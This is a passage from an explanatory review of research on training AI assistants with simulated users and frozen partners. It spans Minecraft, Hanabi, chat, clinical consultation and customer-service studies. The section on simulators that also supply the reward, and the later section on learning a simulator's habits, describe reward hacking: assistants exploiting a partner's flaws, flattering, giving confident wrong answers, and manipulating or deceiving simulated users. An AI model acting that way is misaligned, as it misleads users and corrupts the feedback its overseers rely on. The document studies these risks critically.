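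Memory was essential for AssistanceZero, unlike for PPO. Without it, the helper built nothing useful. AssistanceZero needed search only during training. A trained helper that acted directly on the network's suggested probabilities did as well as one that still planned before each move, so the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game.

The AssistanceZero helper trained for about 8 million timesteps, compared with 5 million for the PPO helper. The extra training probably doesn't explain the difference in their results, since the PPO helper had settled on doing almost nothing and would have learned little from more practice of that kind.

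### Sixteen people with three assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people test the helper that was trained with the planner. Each person received a different house that none of the assistants had seen and built it five times. They first built it alone for practice, then built it four more times in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero helper, with an experienced human player, and with a helper trained by imitation.

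The imitation-trained helper first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 episodes played by a clone, with the blueprint removed. It then learned to copy the human assistant in the nine recorded assisted episodes. Developers train language models in a similar way, first on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

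| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained helper | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero helper | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero helper than when building alone. They were especially impressed by how it responded to corrections. In an example from the project page of Laidlaw and colleagues, the helper had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the helper then broke the rest. The helper treats the person's actions as evidence about the goal, which led to this behaviour without anyone programming it.

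This is good evidence that a helper trained entirely with a frozen partner can be useful to people whose goals it has to infer, even when that partner is based on recordings of only five people. But the study is small, and the test for fewer actions was one-sided, which makes it easier to find a significant improvement. Participants had also built the same house before and could see exactly where each block belonged. Someone designing a house as they go would be less predictable and might change their mind.

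The study also can't show how much the choice of frozen partner mattered, because people never played with the helpers trained with the other seven builders. The imitation-trained helper can't substitute for that comparison because it learned by a different method. Its low rating may also partly reflect a lack of data, since it had only nine episodes of human assistance to copy.

### Planners and clones as partners in Hanabi

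An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), let people compare a helper trained with a piKL partner and one trained with a clone, though the helpers also differed in other ways. It used the card game Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. The researchers cloned a policy from about 235,000 human games, then used piKL to generate 250,000 new games at various values of λ. A second network trained on those games became the frozen partner, which could represent players of different skill without searching during the helper's training.

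The original clone scored 19.7 when playing with a copy of itself. The new partner scored between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the skill level. Hu and colleagues also penalised the new helper for choosing moves that people would rarely make, and let it search before each move in the final games. The helper trained with the ordinary clone had neither addition.

In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed skill played one game with each helper. They averaged 17.2 points with the new helper and 16.7 with the clone-trained one, a difference well within the margin of error. Both averages were higher than the 14.5 points they scored with human experts they didn't know, so even training with the ordinary clone had produced a fairly good teammate.

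In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two helpers for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points in 113 games with the new helper and 21.2 points in 111 games with the clone-trained one (p = 0.097). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with the new helper and 23% with the clone-trained one (p = 0.058). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the experts knew which helper they were playing with.

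The training scores suggest why the clone may have been the worse partner. The clone-trained helper averaged 23.2 points with the clone, 2 points more than it later scored with experts, who were much better players. Hu and colleagues suspect that the helper had learned to exploit the clone's flaws. The new helper had scored between 23.0 and 23.3 with its own partner before they added the search, and it scored only about 1 point lower with experts.

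Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test their three changes separately. Their Hanabi results are consistent with the Minecraft cross-test, but they don't establish that a planner trains a better helper for people than a clone does. Establishing that would require changing only the frozen partner and then testing the helpers with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with language models.

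## Language models in the user's place, 2025 to 2026

In a chat, the frozen partner is a user simulator, a language model that writes messages instead of moving a cook or placing blocks. It receives a private goal, such as getting a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and sends the first message. The assistant and the simulator then take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a limit. Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it, and the score is the assistant's reward.

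The assistant is not shown the user's goal, so its problem resembles that of the Minecraft helper. The judge is given the goal so that it can assess whether the user achieved it. Each action is now a whole reply, which may be hundreds of words long, and an episode may last only a few exchanges. The reward comes from a language model's judgment instead of the rules of a game.

The savings are similar to those in the kitchen. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, one training run took about 96,000 conversations, and the simulator wrote up to four messages in each. People in their later study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that pace, replacing the simulator with people for one run would take up to 8,300 hours and cost about $125,000 at the study's rate of $15 an hour.

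### An assistant that learns to ask

Developers often train chat assistants by rewarding each reply on its own. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this favours answering immediately over asking a clarifying question, even when the request is vague. They used a simulator to predict where each reply would lead the conversation.

Their simulator was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with instructions to play a user who has a hidden goal. To score a reply, the program simulated the next few exchanges and calculated a reward for the whole conversation:

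reward = task score + engagement rating − min(λ × length, 1)

The task score measures the final result, for example whether a program passes its tests. A judge model gives the engagement rating, from 0 to 1. The last term penalises long conversations. The penalty grows at a rate set by λ and is capped at 1. The reward for a reply is the average over its simulated continuations. Simulating two exchanges ahead gave a good balance between better results and extra computing.

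In one example, the simulated user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed the details and supplied an incorrect program. Another asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge that saw only the two replies preferred the guess. Both had a task score of zero, since neither had produced a correct program yet. Judging the replies by what followed favoured the question, because the user's answers led to a program that worked.

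Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In tests with simulated users, one version solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, compared with 11.0% before training. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised its score to 12.5%.

They then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges. Each person worked with the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. People spent the most time with the model instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

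The trained assistant also sometimes asked too many questions. One participant had to repeat information they had already given. In a separate test, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that people prefer. It doesn't show how realistic the simulator has to be, because all the training used the same one.

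### Playing a user or learning from users

Wu and colleagues built their simulator by prompting an existing model, or giving it written instructions. Prompting requires no recordings of people, and most work on training assistants with simulated users has used it. The difficulty is that the existing model is usually an assistant itself, trained to be clear, thorough and agreeable.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model called UserLM on the user's side of 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The method is behaviour cloning applied to messages instead of moves. The model learned to predict each user message from the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the person had stopped writing.

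Researchers also have to give the simulator a goal so that they can direct it towards a task. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each person wanted, because a simulator given a full description would only have to copy it out.

They compared an 8-billion-parameter UserLM with GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
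| Variety of words across first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Human-written, according to a detector of AI text | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stayed in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Kept to its goal when offered something else | 71% | 95% | – |

The researchers tested whether a simulated user stayed in its role by having it ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant then said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real person had.

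Larger assistant models were not reliably better at playing users. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures, whereas UserLM improved on all six when scaled from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Training a user model from one that had not yet been trained as an assistant worked better than starting from one that had.

The choice of simulator changed how capable an assistant appeared. With GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, the average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But part of the drop may have occurred because UserLM revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and added demands of its own in 44% of conversations. No assistant can solve a maths problem if the user leaves out a necessary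 number. Real users also omit information and add demands, but nobody measured whether they do so as often on these tasks.

### Changing only the simulator

A more realistic simulator might still train no better an assistant. Suh and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by training several copies of one assistant, each with a different simulator. The assistant was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

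- The plain role-player followed a prompt that Suh and colleagues took from CollabLLM, with instructions to be vague, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.
- The role-player with real openings began with a first message that a person had sent to ChatGPT, and wrote the rest itself.
- The role-player with personas also began with a real message. In each conversation it might be impatient, type carelessly, or ask for things no assistant can do.
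- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, in much the same way as UserLM. It too began with a real message.

Everything else stayed the same. Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had served the user's goal, and the reward was the average of the two scores. For every goal, the program ran five conversations and made the assistant's replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simulators did not change during training.

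Then 283 people took the user's place. Each chose a writing task and worked on it for at least five exchanges with two of three assistants: one untrained, one trained with the plain role-player, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Both assistants' replies to each message appeared side by side, and the person picked one, explained the choice, and continued from there. A tie counted as half a win.

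| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People could hardly tell the assistant trained with the role-player from an untrained one, even though its score with the role-player had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate improvement, with people still preferring the other reply about four times in ten.

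Participants often described replies from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to what they had said earlier, though some found them too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player but often called them stiff and full of bullet points.

The role-player result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a similar prompt and did please people. But Wu and colleagues started from a larger assistant, used a different model to play the user, and trained specifically on document writing, the same task as in their human study. Their reward included a comparison with a finished document and a penalty for length, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges' opinions. A reward that depends less on judges' opinions may make up for a weaker simulator, though neither study tested this.

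In the human study, the fine-tuned simulator started from real first messages, while the plain role-player invented its own, so some of the 57.3% may come from better opening requests rather than from fine-tuning. People did not try the assistants trained with the other two role-players, so only automatic tests can separate the two effects.

### Personas, larger models and no simulator at all

For the automatic test, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 WildChat requests that they kept out of training. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 points that a good reply should satisfy. Three judge models not used in training checked the replies against these lists.

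| Training partner | Checklist points satisfied | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-player with personas, newer 32-billion-parameter model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 67.9% |
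| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| No simulator, training on single replies | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real openings and personas both raised the score. The fine-tuned simulator still beat the best role-player of the same size in 58.5% of direct comparisons, so its advantage did not come from the openings alone.

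A larger simulator improved the assistant only when the simulator had been fine-tuned on data from real users. Replacing the role-player's model with a newer one more than twice the size brought no significant gain. When the simulators were fine-tuned, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely. The larger fine-tuned model also predicted users' messages better, which supports the second part of this explanation.

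The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the case for simulators. This assistant trained without a partner. It wrote a single reply to a real, unfinished conversation, and the same judges scored the reply. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. It also did better than every assistant trained with a role-player of that size, so training with an unrealistic frozen partner can be worse than training without one.

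Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this method because both ask for one reply to an existing conversation. An assistant gets no credit on WildBench for having asked a good question two messages earlier. In complete conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. People never compared the two assistants, so it is unclear whether they would notice the benefit of practising whole conversations.

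### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with, as Schatzmann and colleagues had done with telephone callers in 2005. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from later conversations between people and newer versions of ChatGPT, and no assistant had trained with it.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
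|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In the corridor example, the helper that adapted to its partner's habit at least earned more with that partner. Here, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored only as well with that role-player as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did. With the second fine-tuned simulator, it scored almost 10 points lower than the other assistant. Training with the more difficult user also prepared the assistant for easy users, but training with the easy user did much less to prepare it for difficult ones.

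Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player that used real openings. When a role-player tested them, the gap between their scores stayed about the same throughout the conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator tested them, both scored lower in later exchanges, but the gap grew because the role-player's assistant fell faster. That assistant had not been trained with the kind of follow-up the simulator wrote. People's preference for the simulator's assistant also tended to strengthen in later exchanges, although there were few comparisons at each point.

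### How far the result reaches

Suh and colleagues used small assistants, with 3 billion parameters for the main results and 1.5 billion for a repeat of the experiment, far fewer than the models behind leading chat products have. A stronger assistant may already handle vague requests and changes of mind, so it may gain less from a realistic simulator. It may also be better at finding a simulator's weaknesses.

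The human study covered only writing, where the simulator seems to matter most. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one trained with the plain role-player. The two did not differ significantly in maths and programming. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. All the conversations were in English.

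Like other clones, the fine-tuned simulator is less reliable in conversations unlike those it learned from. It learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and the new assistant's replies become less like those of the older models as training continues. The simulator sometimes repeated its previous message word for word. The program then made it try again with more randomness, much as Carroll and colleagues had made a stuck cook move at random.

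Suh and colleagues propose starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few exchanges, so that the simulator's errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained on such short stretches may never learn that asking a question now can help much later. Suh and colleagues also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the improved assistant, the same remedy that Carroll and colleagues had proposed for the kitchen.

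### When the simulator also gives the reward

Judges use a lot of computing. Suh and colleagues used four of the eight graphics processors in a training run for the judges, two for the simulator and two to train the assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues removed the judges in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) by having the simulator rate the assistant.

Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment that the assistant never sees. It includes a short first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instructions. For example, the simulated user might think that the assistant misunderstood the request, rate the reply 2, and write only "try something different". The rating becomes the reward, which could therefore capture dissatisfaction that a person wouldn't put into words.

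WildChat records what people wrote but not what they thought, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, infer an assessment for each of about 239,000 exchanges. They then fine-tuned Gemma models, also from Google, to produce both the assessment and the user's message. The assessments these models produce therefore imitate Gemini's guesses about what users thought.

Naous and colleagues compared the simulator's ratings with those of real people in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The simulator's ratings partly reflect what people think, but they often differ from a particular person's rating.

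The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in five ways and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist points satisfied | Computing, in units of 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | Judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
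| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.5 |

Letting the simulator supply the reward cut computing by more than half without lowering the score. The differences among the trained assistants are too small to rank them reliably, since repeated tests of the same assistant varied by up to about 1 point. Fine-tuning helped much less here than in the study by Suh and colleagues. All these simulators started from real first messages and used a smaller model, which may explain part of the difference.

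Having the simulated user also rate the assistant creates a new risk, because one model's mistakes then affect both the conversation and its score. The assistant might raise its score through flattery or a confident wrong answer. In the kitchen, a helper could exploit a clone's odd habits, but the pair still had to serve soup to earn points. A separate judge provides a weaker check of the same kind, since a reply that works on the simulated user may still score poorly with the judge.

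Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only faults that a user could notice, such as a missing part or the wrong format. This is realistic, because people who ask for medical or legal information usually can't check it, but it means that a wrong answer that looks right can receive the highest rating. Suh and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive those users.

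The WildBench scores show no sign of such a failure, and they come from a judge that did not supply the reward during training. But that judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the assessments the simulator learned from, so the judge and the simulator may overlook the same faults, and no people tried these assistants.

### A clinical assistant trained on simulated patients

A doctor can make the wrong diagnosis if a patient leaves out a symptom or the name of a medicine. In *ResidencyRL* (August 2026), Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues used simulated patients to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct medical consultations by text.

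Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients. It was not fine-tuned on real patients' messages, but its prompts were much more detailed than ordinary role-play prompts. A language model wrote about 57,000 cases covering 81 conditions. Each case specifies the patient's illness, medical history, personality and understanding of medicine, and what they will reveal only if asked.

In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She recently started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine that can cause such swelling. If the assistant asks what medicines she takes, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", but she gives the name when asked for it directly. An assistant that stops at the first answer may treat the swelling as an ordinary allergy and leave her on the medicine.

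Some simulated patients are harder still because they play down the symptoms of an emergency, resist going to hospital or try to obtain an unsafe prescription. In the most difficult cases, the patient keeps hiding the truth even when asked directly several times.

A consultation can last up to 60 exchanges. The assistant then submits a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is given the correct diagnosis, grades everything. The treatment plan makes up a third of the positive score and the diagnosis two ninths. The rest covers communication, notes, style and whether the assistant asked about important parts of the patient's history. The program subtracts points for dangerous advice, invented facts and consultations of more than 30 exchanges.

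During training, the typical consultation grew from about 18 exchanges to 23, as the assistant learned to ask more before deciding. With 200 new patients of the difficult kind, it missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5% before training, and failed to ask a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. These are clear improvements, but both failures remain common. The figures also come from the same grading system that supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues report that this system favours the trained model.

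Simulated patients built by other researchers provide a more independent test. On two sets of cases from the AgentClinic benchmark, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one and from 53.5% to 60.0% on the other, but neither gain was statistically significant.

#### What the clinicians compared

Practising doctors then read 97 pairs of consultations. In each pair, the original model and the trained model had interviewed a simulated patient with the same clinician-designed case. Both models ran inside the same supporting software, which experts had tuned for the original model. The doctors did not know which model was which.

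| Aspect | Preferred trained model | No preference | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the treatment plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 62% | 8.2% |

The trained model's greatest advantage was in gathering information, where the doctors preferred it in 90.7% of pairs. They preferred its diagnostic reasoning in 66.0%. They usually saw no difference in the accuracy of its statements.

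The doctors' preference of almost nine to one is strong evidence that the training produced better consultations by professional standards. Doctors can recognise a missing question or an unsafe plan in a transcript, and their judgement doesn't depend on the automatic grader. The preference is also far larger than any in the writing study, although the two studies can't be compared directly because their tasks, models and raters all differ.

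The doctors could not judge how real patients would respond, because the study included none. A real person might give up after 15 questions, misunderstand one of them, mention something that no case writer thought of, or ignore the advice. The doctors rated 99 of 100 consultations as realistic, which means that the simulated patients wrote plausible messages, but they could still be more patient, consistent or truthful than most people.

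In a separate review, cancer specialists found such a fault in the trained model. It often asked several questions in one message, which they worried could overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer. The booking systems of 2005 had also learned to do this with simulated callers. Liévin and colleagues had instructed their simulated patients to answer only the first question when a message contained several. This may make the model use an extra exchange, but a simulated patient never becomes too upset to continue.

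The preference also doesn't show that anyone's health would improve, because the case file determines the simulated patient's true illness and the patient never takes the treatment. The study also doesn't show which features of the simulated patients caused the gains, since Liévin and colleagues did not train a second model with simpler patients. They say that consultations with human actors and studies with real patients must come next.

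## How far simulated users differ from people, and what helpers learn from it, 2026

Naous and colleagues compared simulated messages with recorded ones, but the people in those recordings had chosen their own tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulator and the real world.

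### The same customers, played by people and by models

The customers come from τ-bench, which tests customer-service assistants on 165 tasks about flights and online orders. Each task has a database, a set of company rules and a description of what the customer wants. The assistant can look up and change records, and it passes if the database ends in the right state. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues replaced that model with people and kept everything else the same, including the assistant, GPT-5.2.

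Three separate groups of participants worked through all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The size of the differences between these groups gives a standard for judging the simulators.

The human conversations may be a little tidier than those of real customers. The participants were playing a role, so they had no money or travel plans at stake. GPT-5 also checked whether they had played the role properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but one of the researchers would have kept six of those.

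### How the User-Sim Index works

The User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores:

- **Style** covers features such as message length, politeness and the use of dashes.
- **Information** covers how many details the customer gives and how early.
- **Clarification** covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions and objections.
- **Reactions** covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.
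- **Outcomes** compares how often the assistant succeeds with the simulator and with people.
- **Ratings** compares the simulator's opinion of a conversation with a person's.

For the first four, a program counts words and patterns in the customer's messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. The politeness score is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. Each of the four scores is the average over its features.

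To compare outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty. In each band, they took the absolute difference between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, then averaged the differences over all tasks. Without the bands, a simulator that made moderate tasks 20 points too easy and hard ones 20 points too hard might look perfect on average, because the errors could cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators do overestimate success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on challenging ones.

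The table gives some of the scores, with outcome errors converted so that 100 is a perfect match. The top row compares groups of people with one another.

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
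| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it still scored almost 17 points below people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with a different assistant, the ranking hardly changed.

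How human a simulator seems can depend on the task. UserLM scored surprisingly low here, given that it had looked far more human than GPT-4o in tests by Naous and colleagues. Those tests used the kind of casual chat that UserLM had learned from. Here it had to play a particular customer with a given order number, and it sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent.

#### What the index can miss

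An average of six scores can hide the one that matters most for a given purpose. GPT-3.5-turbo has a higher index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its outcome error is about four times as large (0.339 versus 0.081). Someone choosing a partner to train an assistant might reasonably prefer the simulator that makes tasks about as hard as people do, even if it overuses dashes. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the scores separately.

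The four behaviour scores also compare averages over everyone. If half of all customers were always polite and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in every second message would get a perfect politeness score. As in the corridor example, an assistant that trained with it would never meet either kind of customer. The word counts are also crude, since the score for reactions counts emotional words in all messages, not only those that follow an assistant's mistake.

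Because the index rewards closeness to an average, a simulator could in principle score higher than people do. A score of 95 would beat the 92.7 in the top row, but it would mean that the simulator's averages were closer to those of the human groups than the groups' averages were to each other, not that the simulator was more human than a person. A developer could reach such a score by adjusting the number of short messages and polite words, without giving the simulated customer any of a real customer's goals. Zhou and colleagues kept their human conversations out of training for this sort of reason, and advise using separate sets of people to improve a simulator and to test it.

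Another question is which people a simulator should resemble. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their main language. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

### An easier customer than a real one

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did, but the four models built to imitate people made them harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those four models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

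The conversations suggest that the general-purpose models were easier to serve because they wrote longer, more helpful messages. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, had to identify themselves again after an authentication error, and needed eight messages in all. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. When the assistant opened the wrong booking in another task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the assistant could do.

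Google Research's *ConvApparel* lists similar faults in simulated users, including wordiness, knowledge a customer wouldn't have and unreasonable patience. The patience especially helps an assistant, which can then ask any number of questions.

Newer models may play even easier customers. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, as the assistant, succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% of those with three leading models as users. But Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the rise comes from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

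Telling a simulator to be more difficult did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, object, and get frustrated after errors, then compared it with the standard version on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Instructions to be more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
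| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome error (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and became less like people on several other measures. The trial was small and tested one prompt. Suh and colleagues had found that giving a role-player personas made it a better training partner, so instructions may still help an assistant learn even when they make the simulated user a worse match for people.

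#### Kinder ratings

Simulated users can also provide the reward, as in Naous and colleagues' October 2026 work, so it matters whether they judge an assistant as people do. In the customer-service study, participants filled in a survey after each conversation. Language models answered the same questions about the same conversations, so any disagreement comes from the raters rather than from differences between the conversations.

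GPT-5.1's ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's, but it rated the experience of using the assistant much higher than people did. It overrated how human the assistant seemed by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, more than half of the possible range. It also overrated people's willingness to use the assistant again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. An assistant trained on such ratings would be penalized too little for being stiff or tiresome.

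The database check's results also differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either could be wrong, because customers can't see whether the assistant broke a company rule, and some of the test's own answers contain errors. The check also passes both completed bookings and correct refusals, which customers experience very differently.

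### Learning a simulator's habits

A simulated customer can mislead an assistant even when the reward is accurate. In an invented example, a customer is returning a kettle and wants the refund on a gift card. The assistant can ask directly where the refund should go, or it can ask "Is there anything else I should know?" and then refund the original payment card unless the customer says otherwise.

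A simulator has its instructions in its context, so it mentions the gift card 98% of the time when asked the vague question. Most people haven't thought about the refund yet and answer "no", so only 40% mention it. Suppose the direct question gets both to mention it 95% of the time.

| Assistant's question | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | 98% | 40% |
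| "Where should the refund go?" | 95% | 95% |

Reinforcement learning will favour the vague question because it gets more reward in training. The database check is correct every time, but the simulator's habit of reciting its instructions, which no person has, misleads the assistant. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns more generally that if some wording pressures a simulated user into cooperating, enough reinforcement learning will find it, even if people would not respond that way.

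#### The LOGIGEN experiment

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by varying how predictable the simulator was. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of the tasks from a large set they had built for customer-service assistants, with a database check as the reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user for both copies.

The only difference was the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At 0.1, the simulator nearly always picks the most likely word, so its phrasing stays much the same. At 1.0, it picks each word with the probability the model gives it, so its replies vary more.

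Zeng and colleagues then tested both assistants on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test, with two models in the customer's place.

| | Trained with the predictable user (0.1) | Trained with the varied user (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training user | Stayed high | No decline |
| Tested with GPT-4.1, an unfamiliar user | Rose, then fell | Steady or improving, and better in the end |

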